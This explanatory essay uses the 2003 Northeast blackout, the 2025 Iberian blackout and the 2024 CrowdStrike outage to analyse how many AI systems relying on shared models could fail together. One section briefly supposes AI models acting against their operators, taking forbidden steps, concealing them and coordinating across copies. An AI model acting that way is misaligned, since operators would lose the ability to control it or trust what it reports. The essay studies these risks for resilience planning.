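# What cascading outages in civilian systems show about many AI systems failing at once

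## Five ways many systems can fail together

A cascading outage starts in one part of a system and spreads as each failure strains other parts until they fail too. The best-known example is the 2003 power failure that began in Ohio and blacked out about 50 million people. Large outages can also happen without spreading. In 2024, a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, but no computer's crash caused another's. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite both events as evidence about a risk that has no full precedent. Banks, hospitals, utilities and offices increasingly give work to the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could appear at once in every organization that uses it. It is unclear how much past outages can teach us about this risk.

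The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which independent experts wrote for policymakers, warns that a single AI system could come to serve finance, health care and cybersecurity together, making it a single point of failure, a part whose failure disrupts the entire system around it. The experts found no established method for modelling what would follow. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on financial regulation in the United Kingdom, argues that firms each make a sensible choice of supplier but together create a weakness. If a widely used model suffers a correlated failure, a systematic bias, a loss of service or a successful attack, every firm that relies on it is affected at the same time.

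Those four events have little in common beyond the number of firms they reach. Customers notice a loss of service within minutes, while a bias in loan decisions can run for years before anyone measures it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also blurs different kinds of failure. It describes the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers becoming the shared mistakes of a few similar models, and a sentence later says a single point of failure can "cascade into global outage of infrastructure". Shared mistakes and cascades work by different mechanisms, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. It helps to separate them before looking at any particular outage.

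### How infrastructures depend on one another

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) distinguished four kinds of dependence in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, and most work on the subject starts from their classification. They wrote after the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite failed in 1998 and while California's long power crisis was fresh, and they wanted a vocabulary for how trouble in one infrastructure reaches another. Penn State World Campus reprints their examples in its teaching material on the systems behind health care.

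Physical dependence is a need for another system's material output. A coal-fired power station needs the coal that trains deliver, and the railway needs the station's electricity. Cyber dependence is a need for data, as when a grid or a rail network relies on computerised control systems. Geographic dependence comes from location alone. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, although neither affects the other. Logical dependence covers every other link. For example, the oil industry affects road congestion through prices, because more holidaymakers drive when petrol is cheap.

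That last class is the vaguest, and Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, tried to define it more fully. They traced it to human decisions and placed it at the level of management, where prices, laws, business agreements and internal procedures shape what an organisation can do. They also complained that analysts had treated it as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely included it in their assessments. The omission would matter for AI because a utility that uses an outside company's model depends on it through data, but also through a contract, and through habit once its staff have stopped practising the older way of working.

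Rinaldi and his co-authors reserved the word "interdependency" for links that run in both directions. According to the *Interdependency* entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, such links are rare. A hospital that uses an AI model needs the model's provider, but the provider can manage without the hospital. Two hospitals that use the same model don't need each other, but they can fail together because they share the model, just as the power line and the cable can because they share the bridge.

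The kind of dependence is one of six dimensions in the 2001 scheme. Others include how tightly two infrastructures are coupled and whether they are running normally or already under stress. The sixth is the type of failure. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) restates it in three definitions. In a cascading failure, a failure in one infrastructure causes parts of a second to fail. In a common-cause failure, something affects two or more infrastructures at the same time. In an escalating failure, a failure in one infrastructure makes an independent failure in another more severe or slower to repair, as when a telephone outage delays crews repairing a storm-damaged power line. Laprie and colleagues noted that the types can combine, since a common cause can set off a cascade.

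### The patterns, and how to tell them apart

This scheme dates from before organisations handed judgements to AI models. A model can be wrong while running normally, and AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions as well as answer questions, can work together towards a goal. Failures can also coincide by chance, which needs its own category. That makes five patterns, and a bus company on a morning when half its services have gone wrong can illustrate them all.

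**Cascade.** One failure puts load or stress on other parts and makes them fail in turn. A bus breaks down, its passengers wait for the next one, and that bus takes longer to load, falls behind and meets a bigger crowd at every later stop. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* defines a cascade by this progressive weakening, in which each failure makes further failures more likely. An investigator would look for failures whose order follows the links between the parts, and for signs that the second bus would have run on time if the first had not broken down.

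**Common-cause failure.** Several parts fail because they share a fault or meet the same event, and none of them causes the next to fail. For example, every bus that refuelled at the depot overnight has contaminated diesel. Repairing the first bus to stop would not have helped the others, whereas in a cascade it might have saved the whole route. The buses that still run are also good evidence of a common cause, because they will have refuelled somewhere else. Timing alone is weak evidence of how failures are related. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that correlation between failures in services that rely on shared automated components does not demonstrate a cascade.

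**Correlated error.** Two or more systems make mistakes on the same cases more often than independent systems would. All the drivers who learned the route from one trainer misread the same diversion sign and turn into the same dead end. Nothing has broken, and they drive the rest of the route correctly. If two systems each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will err together on about 1% of cases. If both err together on 6%, their errors are correlated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives as one example a set of content-monitoring systems that converge on the same wrong view of which speech to leave alone. A shared fault may well cause such agreement, so the line between correlated error and common-cause failure is not sharp. In practice, a common-cause failure stops or disrupts the parts it affects, usually at an identifiable moment, while correlated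 errors are mixed in with correct answers and are noticed only when someone compares many cases.

**Coordinated action.** Several agents pursue a goal together, either by communicating or because they reason alike. Suppose the bus drivers have all called in sick to press for higher pay. To passengers, this looks the same as a flu outbreak, which would be a common cause. Messages between the drivers would show that they coordinated, and so might a return to work after the company improves its offer, since a better offer would not cure flu. Coordination is harder to establish when there are no messages and each driver stays home because he expects colleagues with the same grievance to reach the same conclusion. An investigator then has to find out whether each driver's choice depended on what he expected the others to do. Agents can also do damage by reacting to one another without a common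 goal. Two trading programs that each sell because the other is selling are in a cascade. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* identifies a gap here, because the instruments that protect the financial system as a whole focus on human failure and not on interactions between agents.

**Coincidence.** The failures overlap in time but have unrelated causes. For example, one bus has a flat tyre on the same morning that another bus's driver oversleeps. People tend to underestimate how often this happens among many systems. If a thousand independent services each fail on one day in a thousand, then on roughly one day in four at least two of them will fail. To test for coincidence, an investigator can compare the number of overlaps with the number that the separate failure rates predict. The investigator can also search for a shared component, such as a program, cloud service or model, that all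 the affected organisations depend on. Finding none is only weak evidence of coincidence, since organisations often do not know what their suppliers rely on.

### How one model reaches many users

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which are webs of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each strength is a number called a weight, and that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights, also called parameters, hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file containing them and suitable hardware can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows. Every copy has the same weights.

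A bank's customer-service assistant and a hospital's note-taker may be copies of the same model. Each organisation writes its own instructions, and each copy receives different material. Their outputs usually also vary a little by chance, because most providers have the software pick among likely words with some randomness. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy, but it causes a failure only when the input triggers it. Engineers call a fault like this, which passes testing and stays inactive until particular conditions arise, a latent defect.

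Most organisations use a model by sending requests over the internet to its provider's servers. These customers share the model's weights, as well as the servers, the network connections, the login system and the filters that screen requests for misuse. Any of these other parts can fail while the model itself is sound. The provider can also replace the model or change the standing instructions that accompany every request, and the change can reach all users without any action on their part. Some providers limit this exposure by letting customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time. A provider can also use a staged release, in which a change goes to a small group first and spreads further only if nothing goes wrong.

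Where a developer has published a model's weights, an organisation can instead download them and run the model on its own machines. An outage at the developer then has no effect. Flaws are harder to repair, though, because the developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Every organisation that has downloaded a flawed model keeps the flaw until it replaces the model.

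Finance offers the clearest measure of how many organisations share a provider. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used models from OpenAI, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. At least 33% must therefore have used both OpenAI and Google. Some of those firms may have a fallback when one provider fails, but only if they have arranged for the other's model to take over. The percentages also don't measure how heavily each firm relies on a model. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, among American businesses that manage their spending through Ramp, 1% account for 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending is only a rough guide to dependence, since a firm may rely on a cheap model for an essential task.

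### Stopping, erring and acting against the operator

The operator of an AI system is the organisation that deploys it and is supposed to direct it. A model can fail its operator in three ways. It can stop, leaving requests unanswered. It can err, giving wrong answers. Or it can act against the operator, taking steps the operator has forbidden or would forbid, in pursuit of some other end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between reliability failures, such as invented facts and flawed code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Acting against the operator is a broader category than loss of control because it includes brief episodes that the operator ends by switching the system off.

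Operators notice some failures and miss others. In their study of power grids, Laprie and colleagues separated signalled failures of the information system, which people detect, from masked ones, which they do not. A masked failure may leave the grid's controllers unaware of trouble elsewhere, as the failed monitoring software did in 2003, or it may trigger unnecessary changes. When a model stops, the failure is signalled, and the operator can switch to a fallback at once. Wrong answers are often masked, in which case the operator has no reason to switch, and the errors pass into loans, prescriptions or repair schedules. Unlike faulty monitoring software, a model that acts against its operator may also deliberately hide what it is doing.

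*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that the harm from an infrastructure failure depends on which functions it reaches, how long it lasts and what alternatives exist. This is also true of all three cases here. The same kind of failure can follow different patterns. Copies of a model can stop together because one server system broke, or because users fleeing a rival's outage overloaded the copies' provider. If a thousand copies act against their operators on the same day, they may be coordinating, or one event may have triggered the same latent defect in each of them. Cutting the channels between copies could break up a plan that depends on messages, but it would do nothing about the defect and little about copies that coordinate because they reason alike.

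## The 2003 blackout: how a cascade works

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost electricity. The blackout spread in about seven minutes, but power took four days to return in some parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts (MW) and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

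Those seven minutes followed several hours of slower trouble around Cleveland and Akron, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. Most of the blackout was a cascade, but shared faults started it, hid it from the people who might have stopped it, and later sped it up.

### Why a lost line overloads its neighbours

Generation and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment, but operators have little control over the route power takes from power stations to customers. It spreads over every available path, with more flowing along those with lower impedance. When a line drops out, power stations keep generating and customers keep drawing power, so the power the line was carrying shifts almost instantly to the remaining lines.

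Suppose four identical lines carry 300 MW into a city, 75 MW each, and each can safely carry 110 MW. If one fails, the other three carry 100 MW each and the city's supply is unaffected. If a second fails before anyone has reduced the flow, the remaining two carry 150 MW each, far above their limit. Each failure removes one line, but the second does more harm because the first has used up most of the spare capacity.

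An overloaded line can fail in two ways. Current heats the metal, which expands and makes the line sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree and flows to the ground. Protective devices called relays detect this short circuit and disconnect the line, which engineers call tripping. A relay can also trip a line without a short circuit, because a severe overload produces much the same readings as a distant short circuit.

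Grid operators guard against such sequences with the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid be able to lose any one line or generator without overloading anything else. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to adjust the grid to meet the rule again. According to the Task Force's modelling, FirstEnergy's lines met the rule until 15:05 that afternoon. Nobody corrected the problem after that, largely because the people responsible didn't know the lines had stopped meeting the rule.

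### Two control rooms lose track of the grid

MISO oversaw reliability across the region that included FirstEnergy. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate flows and voltages. A second program used the results to check which further outages would cause overloads. At about 12:15 the estimator began to give bad results because its model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had both programs working by 13:07. To find the problem, he had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

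MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then a tree had tripped another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, and the model didn't include that change either. Losing this line didn't significantly affect FirstEnergy's power flows, and it mattered only because it kept the estimator from working. MISO's tools were not back to normal until 16:04, two minutes before the wider cascade began.

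Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing spare capacity. Two of the generating units that normally supplied Cleveland and Akron were already unavailable when a third, the 597-MW Eastlake 5, tripped at 13:31. The company replaced the lost output by importing more power, which increased the load on its lines.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working. Operators cannot watch every reading from a large grid, so they rely on alarms to alert them when a line trips or a voltage leaves its normal range. Measurements still reached the control room and neighbouring organisations. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to alert operators that the software had failed, and they took the silence to mean that nothing had changed.

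FirstEnergy's operators then dismissed better information because they relied on an outdated picture of the grid. At 14:32 AEP, a neighbouring utility, telephoned to ask about a line that had tripped and come back. The operators had seen nothing and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, and at 15:42 its operator told the control room, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." That same minute, a FirstEnergy operator told the company's computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. They had been working on failed servers since 14:54 but had not told the control room, and nobody had told them about the alarms.

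### Three lines and the trees beneath them

Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three of its 345-kilovolt (kV) lines. Harding–Chamberlin tripped first, at 15:05:41, while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Hanna–Juniper tripped at 15:32:03, at 88%, and a tree-trimming crew nearby saw it touch a tree. Star–South Canton, the line AEP had asked about, tripped for the last time at 15:41:35, at 93% of its emergency rating.

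*Tracking the Blackout bug*, The Register's article on the software failure, says the lines "sagged into unkempt trees". The Task Force places more emphasis on the trees, which had grown into space that FirstEnergy should have kept clear. Sag may have contributed, but the lines were operating within their limits. Harding–Chamberlin was at 44% of its rating and would not have sagged excessively even with no wind to cool it.

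The industry's standards body, then called the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), reached the same view in its own investigation. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* calls the three losses "common mode failures", another term for common-cause failures. Its investigators judged that with clear ground under the lines and calm weather, the chance of all three tripping at random within 30 minutes would have been extremely small.

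Load still influenced the timing. After Harding–Chamberlin tripped, Hanna–Juniper picked up the largest share of its power, grew hotter and sagged further. When Hanna–Juniper tripped, Star–South Canton's load jumped from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. The three losses therefore fit two of the patterns, common cause and cascade. Better tree-trimming would have saved all three lines, and saving the first line alone might have delayed or prevented the loss of the other two.

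Power now shifted onto the smaller 138-kV lines that served Cleveland and Akron. Sixteen of them eventually failed, and parts of Akron lost power. One line, Dale–West Canton, carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Its loss pushed the load on Sammis–Star, the last 345-kV route from southeastern to northern Ohio, above 120% of its rating. Sammis–Star tripped two seconds later.

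### From Ohio to New York

The Sammis–Star line had not touched anything when it tripped. Its relay had a backup setting, called zone 3, that detects short circuits well beyond the far end of the line and trips the line if other relays have not cleared them within a second or two. A short circuit causes high current and low voltage. The overload on Sammis–Star did too, so the relay tripped the line as designed, even though there was no short circuit.

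For three minutes the grid kept settling after each loss. Then two more 345-kV lines in Ohio tripped, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, and Cleveland and Toledo began drawing power through Michigan. Starting at 16:10:36, lines across Michigan tripped, which cut Detroit off from the power stations to its west. At 16:10:38.6 the last large line along the southern shore of Lake Erie tripped.

Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw outside power only through Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700 as electricity went around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania and New York. The surge tripped the lines between those two states. By 16:10:45 most of the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, without enough generation to meet its own demand. Within seconds it began to break into smaller electrical islands, most of which blacked out.

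More than 508 generating units at 265 power stations shut down. Only 6% of them tripped before the line along Lake Erie opened, and 84% tripped after the islands had formed. Most had nothing wrong with them, but their protective equipment disconnected them because the voltage or frequency on the grid had moved beyond the equipment's limits. This kept the machines in good condition for the restart but left each island with less power. The Task Force found that some units were set to disconnect even when they were in no danger.

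Zone 3 relays, and others with similar settings, tripped another thirteen important lines in the first five minutes. The Task Force calls them the "common mode of failure" that sped up the cascade's spread. Without them, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for up to 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something, and operators might have had time to understand what was happening. The similar settings were another shared fault, this time within the cascade, because they made the relays respond in the same unhelpful way as overloads spread from line to line.

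The cascade stopped for several reasons. The swings in voltage and current weakened with distance, and to the south and west, dense networks of higher-voltage lines could absorb them. The long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early, which shielded the areas behind them. Québec kept its power almost everywhere because it was connected to its neighbours mainly by direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily. Most of New England was cut off from the collapsing grid but kept its power, because it had enough generation and because automatic equipment disconnected some customers to keep the rest supplied (load shedding).

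### The alarm program and its backup

FirstEnergy's control system ran on several servers, with a standby to take over if one failed. At 14:41 the server hosting the stalled alarm program failed because of the stall, a backlog of data, or both. The system automatically moved everything on that server to the standby, including the alarm program, which was still stalled, and the standby failed 13 minutes later.

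A spare server protects against a broken machine, but here the fault was in the program, and the spare received the same program in the same condition. The computer staff restarted the first server at 15:08 and checked that all its processes were running, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back, and the alarms were still not working. Fixing them required shutting down and restarting the entire control system. Staff discussed this with the operators after 15:42 and decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information. They restarted the system early the next morning, which fixed the problem.

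The bug was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order or at the same instant. In FirstEnergy's system, two processes that should have taken turns gained permission to write to the same block of data at the same time. They corrupted the data, and the alarm program went into an endless loop.

The Register reports that this could happen only within a window of milliseconds. Engineers from GE Energy, which made the software, worked through about a million lines of code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. To reproduce the failure in a laboratory, they had to add delays to the system while feeding it alarms. They found the bug about eight weeks after the blackout. According to GE Energy, the software had previously run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing.

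More than 100 utilities used the same product, and GE Energy sent all of them a correction, but the company knew of no other utility where the defect had caused a failure. A shared defect makes many systems fail together only if it is triggered in all of them at about the same time, and a coincidence measured in milliseconds on one computer is very unlikely to recur on another the same afternoon. FirstEnergy's standby server failed without a second coincidence, because it took over a program that had already stalled.

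### The arithmetic of a cascade

The simplest mathematical description of a cascade needs one number. Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure then leads to m failures on average in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If T is the average total, it consists of the first failure plus m others, each of which starts a cascade of its own with the same average total. So T = 1 + mT, which gives

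T = 1/(1 − m), provided that m is less than 1.

At m = 0.5, one failure leads on average to two in total, counting itself. At m = 0.9 it leads to ten, and at m = 0.99 to a hundred. At m = 1, most cascades in the model are still short, but a few are so large that the average is infinite. Above 1, there is some chance that a cascade will continue until nothing is left to fail.

The formula shows why a grid can seem safe until shortly before it collapses. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average total number of failures from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. If a common cause produces three initial failures instead of one, the average total triples even if m stays the same. On a real grid, m would also rise, because losing three lines leaves less spare capacity than losing one.

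Engineers call this a branching process, and they fit more elaborate versions to outage data. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), for example, uses one to estimate how much demand will be disconnected when the total number of line outages is known. The method ignores much of the physics, and m is not really constant, since it depends on where a failure happens and how much load the other lines carry. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) argues that a rough model is still better than leaving cascades out altogether when there is too little data or computing power for a detailed one.

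The N-1 rule is meant to keep m close to zero by ensuring that no single loss causes another. Several things pushed m up on 14 August. Air conditioning had raised demand, as on any hot afternoon. The wind at Akron, which cools the lines, dropped from about 5 knots at 14:00 to 2 knots an hour later. Eastlake 5 was out of service, and FirstEnergy was importing 21% of the power its customers needed. Each lost line then left less spare capacity on the others. The zone 3 relays raised m further by disconnecting lines that could have carried an overload for longer.

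Operators could have lowered m by cutting demand. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the blackout. That is about a fortieth of the demand eventually lost. But FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding for such an emergency, and its operators did not shed load by hand.

### Was it a software failure?

The Task Force sorted the official causes into four groups, which don't include the race condition. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the Cleveland–Akron area was. FirstEnergy did not recognise that its system was deteriorating. It had let trees grow too close to its lines. MISO and its neighbour PJM, which oversaw the regional grid, had not given effective help as events unfolded.

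NERC objected to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Its investigators wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", and they treated the software the same way. The causes they listed were decisions and omissions that FirstEnergy could have corrected without finding the bug. FirstEnergy had nothing to detect an alarm failure, and its computer staff had no formal procedure for telling operators about one. The staff did not fully test the alarms after the restart, and the control room had no other display that showed the state of the grid at a glance.

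Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, saw more of a software problem. He told The Register that the makers of critical systems neglect a large body of research on building reliable programs. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute replied, in effect, that some faults will escape any amount of testing. If Kropp is right, NERC's emphasis is more useful, because a utility can prepare for an alarm failure without knowing what will cause it.

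NERC also said that each of its causes was necessary, so that removing any one of them could have stopped the sequence. This is easier to accept for the trees than for the alarms. Trimmed trees would have prevented this sequence without anyone having to make a timely decision. Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators an hour between the loss of Harding–Chamberlin and the loss of Sammis–Star, but the operators would still have had to use it well, with no simulator training for emergencies and few switches for cutting demand quickly from the control room. AEP and PJM knew by about 15:35 that Star–South Canton was overloaded, but they were still discussing what to do when it tripped, and the Task Force found that the remedy they were considering would have made little difference.

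### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Cascades can spread through excessive voltage as well as overloaded lines. On 28 April 2025, high voltage caused the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal to collapse. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's findings, reports that more than 50 million people lost power. Portugal was without electricity for up to 12 hours and some regions of Spain for up to 16.

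Alternating-current grids carry reactive power as well as the power that customers use. Reactive power sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Too little of it lowers the voltage, and too much raises it. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus that other equipment has to absorb, and in Spain generators absorbed part of it. When high voltage made a generator disconnect, the grid lost what that generator had been absorbing, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

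The trouble began with two spells of oscillation between 12:03 and 12:22, when power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed them, partly by reducing Spain's exports, but this also left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. The operators had other equipment to absorb reactive power, called shunt reactors, but they had disconnected some of these while the voltage was low during the oscillations and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

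Large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the main grid there was at 417.9 kV, which is still below the usual European ceiling of 420 kV. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces within the next two seconds. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected, which protected the rest of Europe, apart from a small area of southern France that was briefly affected.

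The panel found no single root cause, but here too a shared weakness contributed to the cascade. Many renewable plants followed the same rules, so they responded to rising voltage in the same unhelpful way. Spain also allowed its 400-kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 kV, which left no margin. Others disconnected earlier because their owners had set the protection below the required threshold.

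*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects some commentators' claims that the blackout was caused by too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. It quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. The way renewable plants handled voltage contributed to the blackout, but so did conventional generators, several of which often failed to provide the voltage support the rules required.

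Automatic load shedding might have saved Ohio in 2003, but in 2025 it worked as designed in Spain and Portugal and could not stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance. It does not cure high voltage and can make it worse, because it lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Operators also had no time to step in. Only 24 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and Spain's separation from France, while FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had an hour between the first line failure and the point of no return. The panel therefore recommended that shunt reactors switch on automatically.

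## The CrowdStrike update: one fault in millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed after the security company CrowdStrike sent them a faulty file. Unlike the failures in Ohio and Spain, these crashes did not make further crashes more likely. The file contained settings for Falcon, a program already on the machines that watches for signs of intrusion, and it triggered a defect that had been in Falcon since February. CrowdStrike distributed the file for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC.

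### Software with control of the whole machine

Windows runs software at two levels of trust. Word processors and browsers run in user mode, where Windows can close a program that goes wrong and keep the rest of the computer working. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and code that runs there can control the entire machine. Falcon's sensor, the part installed on each computer, includes a driver that runs in the kernel.

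Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies, including Microsoft, put drivers in the kernel. A kernel driver can see files and programs as they appear, and block them. It can load early in startup, before malicious software that tries to hide from it. It can also be faster, and it is hard for an intruder to switch off, even with administrator rights. But kernel code cannot fail and restart the way an ordinary program can, so a serious error in it halts the computer.

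For this reason CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor gradually. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each version went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But attackers invent techniques too quickly for this process to keep up, so CrowdStrike also sent out what it calls Rapid Response Content, files of behaviour patterns for the sensor to look for. These files went to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to run an older sensor.

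The company regarded the files as less risky because they contain data, not code. Microsoft had tested and signed the driver, but it could not check the files. David Weston, who runs operating system security at Microsoft, says in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft’s Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident* that only CrowdStrike knows how to interpret the files. A driver that has passed every test can still crash when it reads data that nobody tested it with.

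### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024, could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, channels that programs use to exchange data. When Windows reports activity on a pipe, the driver puts facts about the event in a list and compares it with patterns in a file numbered 291. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of the patterns, which had 21 fields, and the code that built the list, which supplied only 20 values.

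For almost five months this did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the driver never needed to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests missed the fault because all 12 test cases also had a wildcard in that field. A stress test on 5 March also passed, and the four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers between then and 24 April worked as intended.

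On 19 July the company released two more patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field. CrowdStrike checks such files before release with a program called the Content Validator. The file passed because the program compared the new patterns with the definition, which specified 21 fields, and did not check how many values the driver would actually supply.

Each machine that received the file crashed at the next report of pipe activity. The driver stored its 20 values as a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. To get a 21st, it read whatever lay just past the end of the list and treated that as an address, an error programmers call an out-of-bounds read. It checked that the address was not zero, then tried to read from it. The address did not point to valid memory, so Windows halted. Checking the requested position against the length of the list would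 have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July.

Supplying the 21st value, testing with something other than a wildcard, or loading the new patterns into a real sensor before release would also have prevented the outage. None of these fixes required an operator to make a good decision in a hurry, whereas working alarms in Ohio would have.

The alarm bug in Ohio took a rare coincidence to set off, but this latent defect was triggered by a particular entry in a file together with pipe activity, which is routine on Windows. The company delivered that file to millions of machines within 78 minutes.

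### Why withdrawing the file did not revive the machines

At 05:27 CrowdStrike replaced the file with a good version, which protected machines that had not yet received the bad one but did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor keeps its pattern files on the computer's disk, and its driver loads early in startup. A restarted computer therefore read the same bad file and crashed again, generally before it could download the replacement. CIO Dive describes machines that restarted endlessly or ended up in recovery mode.

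Receiving the replacement file would have been enough to fix an affected computer. CrowdStrike told customers in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* that a computer could safely have both versions on its disk, because the sensor would use the newer one. But the usual way of delivering a file required the computer to stay on. The driver loaded before everything else, which helped it catch intruders but also meant it could crash the computer before any ordinary means of repair could start.

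Technicians mostly had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and issued a recovery tool (Microsoft, 2024). CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of the number before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was close to complete after ten days. Many machines came back within hours, but the last repairs took far longer than the 78 minutes in which the update did its damage.

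### Who escaped

No crash led to another, so a technician who saved one machine at 04:15 would have saved only that machine. The order of the crashes would have depended on when each machine received the file and next used a pipe. An airline and a hospital with no connection to each other failed in the same hour because both were CrowdStrike customers.

The machines that kept working also show that this was a common-cause failure. Macs and Linux machines that ran Falcon were unaffected because the update was for Windows sensors. Windows machines were unaffected if their sensor was older than version 7.11 or if they were offline for the whole 78 minutes. The update went out just after midnight in New York, where computers switched off for the night were safe, and early afternoon in Sydney. A machine that lacked one of the conditions for the fault could keep working on the same office network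 as a dozen crashed ones. The crashes did not spread from one computer to the next, but harm did reach patients and passengers through organisations that needed the crashed computers.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. It attributes the wide effects to the many CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. Home computers make up much of the Windows total and seldom run Falcon, CrowdStrike's software. Market share measured in machines was therefore a poor guide to the risk. A more useful measure would have been the share of hospitals, airports or emergency call centres that could not work without machines running Falcon. Device counts also leave out the working terminals that depend on a crashed server, and one server can idle a hundred of them.

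### What a shared fault does to a backup

Organisations protect essential services by keeping a spare. Suppose that each of two servers has a probability of 0.01 of being down at a given moment, and the service survives as long as one of them works. If their failures are independent, the probability that both are down is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each server's failures come from a cause that disables both. Each server's 0.01 then divides into 0.001 for shared failures and 0.009 for failures of its own. The service is lost if the shared cause occurs, or if both servers happen to fail separately:

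0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, or about 0.0011.

That is about eleven times the figure for independent servers, although each server is as reliable as before. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta. Nearly all of the result comes from the first term, so the chance of losing the service is roughly beta times the chance of losing one server.

Adding more spares then helps very little. With three independent servers, the probability that all are down would be one in a million. With a tenth of failures shared, it is still about 0.0010, because the shared cause takes down the third server too. Halving beta helps much more, lowering the probability for two servers to about 0.0006.

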